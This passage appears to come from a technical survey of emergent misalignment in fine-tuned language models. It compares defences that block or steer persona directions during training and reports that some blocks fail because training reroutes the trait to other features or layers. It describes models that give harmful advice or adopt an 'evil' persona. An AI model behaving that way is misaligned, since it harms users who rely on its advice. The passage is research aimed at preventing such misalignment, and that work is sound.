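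Nadaf's removal had a serious side effect. The model's score for giving bad advice on one subject, which it was supposed to learn, fell from 0.902 to zero. Part of this fall was inevitable because the score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result. Even so, the experiment cannot show whether the removal specifically prevented misalignment or took away the model's ability to play any bad character.

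He also tried blocking the same directions in the parameter gradient, which is a more direct test of whether the concept has a location in the update. He removed them from the gradients of the matrices that write into the residual stream, so that no update could write along them. This had no effect, with the model giving misaligned answers in 26.6 percent of samples, compared with 26.7 percent without the block. The two experiments differed in which matrices they trained as well as in what they blocked, but each had its own control.

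The algebra suggests why the block in the weights failed. A matrix W with input x produces an output whose component along v is

x · (W × v)

Removing v from the gradient keeps W × v fixed, but the input x can still change. Suppose a matrix computes the reckless component as twice the second entry of its input, and the block keeps that factor fixed. If updates to an earlier layer raise the second entry from 0 to 0.5, the reckless component still rises from 0 to 1. The old weights already write along v whenever they receive the right input, so the model does not need to learn to do so.

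In another run, Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient along the directions, and the model gave misaligned answers in 11.5 percent of samples. This part was therefore enough to produce some misalignment, although the model could become just as misaligned without it.

Nadaf took a different set of weight directions from the accumulated updates of models that had already become misaligned. Preventing fine-tuning from moving the weights along these directions lowered the margin between misaligned and aligned answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions. But the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6 to 20.9 percent, and the model became much worse at portraying a bad character on request.

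### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Their method needs only a plain-language description of a character trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For the trait "evil", the model answers the same questions under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be helpful. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two sets of instructions.

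Researchers can use the vector to predict how a data set will change a model before training. Drake and Eberstadt describe how Chen and colleagues screen data by projecting it onto the vector, much like the simple filter that Kowal and colleagues tested. Drake and Eberstadt's own predictor instead measures how much the misaligned persona helps a model fit the data. It correctly ranked four data sets by how much misalignment they caused, though a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of doing the same.

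Another use is preventive steering, which adds the vector to the activations during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards. It may seem odd to prevent a trait by adding it. But if the vector already supplies the trait, the training data give the weights no reason to learn it. Suppose the loss on some harmful data is lowest when the activation has a value of 1 along v, and the original model supplies 0. If nothing else matters and training runs to completion, the possible interventions have these results:

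| During training | Value the weights learn to supply | Value after the intervention ends |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 |
| Add 1 along v | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 1 along v | 2 | 2 |
| Remove the component along v | 0 | 0 |

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) independently tested preventive steering in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with seven billion weights on four kinds of subtly harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions on the subject of the training. A good defence should keep the first percentage low and leave the second unchanged.

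| Training data | General, no defence | General, with steering | Same subject, no defence | Same subject, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Steering reduced general misalignment by 97 percent on average, but only the model trained on code fully learned its narrow task. Steering did not interfere with harmless tasks, such as answering questions in Faroese, when the model learned from fixed examples. It failed badly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. Ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66 to 91 percent. With weak steering, accuracy stayed at 66 percent, and with the strength used in the other experiments, it fell to 38 percent. The vector may have spoiled the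 attempts from which the model was supposed to learn.

Kaczér and colleagues got almost the same protection, 94 percent, by mixing in 5 percent carefully selected harmless examples, and the models still learned their narrow tasks. This method does not use a direction during training, so preventing a trait does not by itself show that a researcher has found where the update represents it.

Drake and Eberstadt provide better evidence about the direction, because they tested the opposite intervention with random controls. Steering a model away from the misaligned persona while it trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned afterwards, as expected from the arithmetic above. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 percent in a model with 32 billion weights, and from about 24 to 50 percent in one with seven billion. Steering with random vectors of the same length did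 not raise the share in either model.

### Does learning find another route?

In February 2026, Goodfire argued in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that blocking a concept by removing a predetermined direction from the gradient will eventually fail if the data require that concept, because the model will find another way to express it. In Goodfire's example, a model trains on mathematics problems solved in the style of a pirate. Researchers might want the model to learn the mathematics without the pirate speech, but according to the essay, removing the pirate directions from the gradient does not work.

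The company sells interpretability work and has an interest in this conclusion. The essay promotes a programme called "intentional design", which Goodfire presents as the alternative to fighting against the gradient. It reports no measurements for the pirate example and does not describe the algorithm that would solve it. It does show how the example's gradient divides among the features of a sparse autoencoder, using a score for each feature:

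score = average over tokens of (feature's activation × (feature's direction · error signal))

Some high-scoring features concern useful mathematics, while others concern pirate speech or sentences that begin with "So". The essay calls this dissecting a gradient update, but the calculation uses only activations and error signals in the residual stream, so it does not show which weights would change.

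Independent experiments support part of the argument. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, looked for features that could cause misalignment when they strengthened them in the original model and reduce it when they weakened them in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning they penalised any movement of these features in the harmful direction:

penalty = λ × sum over features of (harmful change from the original model)²

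Across six kinds of training data, this cut emergent misalignment by 93 percent. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow tasks fell by about 4 percent. But the misalignment returned with longer training, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the model had switched to other features or layers. Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues had a similar failure when they penalised a trait's direction, because training then represented the trait along other directions.

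Two findings give good reason to expect alternative routes. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) calculated the direction in activation space that would most promote a concept in each of several contexts. The directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles in early layers and more similar in later ones, but in most of the models their cosine stayed below 0.2. A single fixed direction therefore misses much of what could promote the concept in any particular text. Drake and Eberstadt also found that two differently constructed persona directions, with a cosine between 0.35 and 0.55, could each make the same base model misaligned.

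But some blocks have kept working. Nadaf removed several directions from the activations, and this still prevented misalignment after a second pass through the data, the point at which he says Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty stopped working. Complete removal may be harder to get around than a penalty, because a penalty only discourages use of the feature and leaves it available to later layers. Casademunt and colleagues' results also suggest that blocking a direction doesn't always fail quickly.

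Whether a block holds may depend largely on whether the data require the blocked concept. A model can't reproduce pirate speech without representing it in some form, so if one route is blocked, every training text pushes the model to find another. But a model can write insecure code without adopting a reckless character in every conversation, so the data may push less strongly towards another route to that character. Goodfire's claim is explicitly about concepts that the data require, while the successful blocks mostly concern an unwanted side effect. Nadaf's model, which failed its narrow task, might be a case where a required concept stayed blocked, but the overlap between his two scores makes this uncertain. None of these experiments followed a complete block through very long training, so they don't show whether such a block would eventually fail.

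If a concept forms elsewhere when part of the update is blocked, that part is not necessary, but ordinary training may still use it. Suppose the menu model normally learns its nut warnings in layer 10, but learns them in layer 12 when a researcher freezes layer 10. The ordinary update still puts the warnings in layer 10, even though the model can learn them without changing that layer. The researcher would have to examine the unblocked run as well to discover this.

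### Locating a concept and editing it

Even a correct location can be of little use for making changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) showed this for facts. It studied causal tracing, which disrupts the words for a fact's subject, restores the original activation at one place in the network, and measures how much this helps the model recover the right answer. The size of the tracing effect at each layer did not indicate which layer was best to edit.

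Hase and colleagues explain that tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model processes a sentence, whereas editing identifies weights that can be changed to alter the model's answer. A change in one layer can override information carried by another, so they conclude that a successful edit is not further evidence for a location found by tracing.

Later work supports the same conclusion. Wang and Veitch made a model more truthful by editing randomly chosen attention heads, and Nadaf found that a direction that controls behaviour in activations can be a poor guide to the weights. He tried three edits on misaligned models, and all of them failed. In one, he subtracted the part of the accumulated update that corresponded to the persona directions, but this was only 0.3 percent of the update, and removing it did not reduce misalignment. In another, he stopped the output matrices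 from writing along the directions. The edited model became misaligned again at the same steering strength as the unedited one, and when he extracted the directions again, about 97 percent of what he found lay in the space he had cleared.

Nadaf warns that all three edits translated activation directions into weight directions in the same simple way, so a better translation might succeed. The experiment where training a single subcomponent destroyed a small model's German gives some reason for optimism. The decomposition in that experiment found an effective place to edit, but it divided up the weights themselves rather than starting from a direction in the activations.
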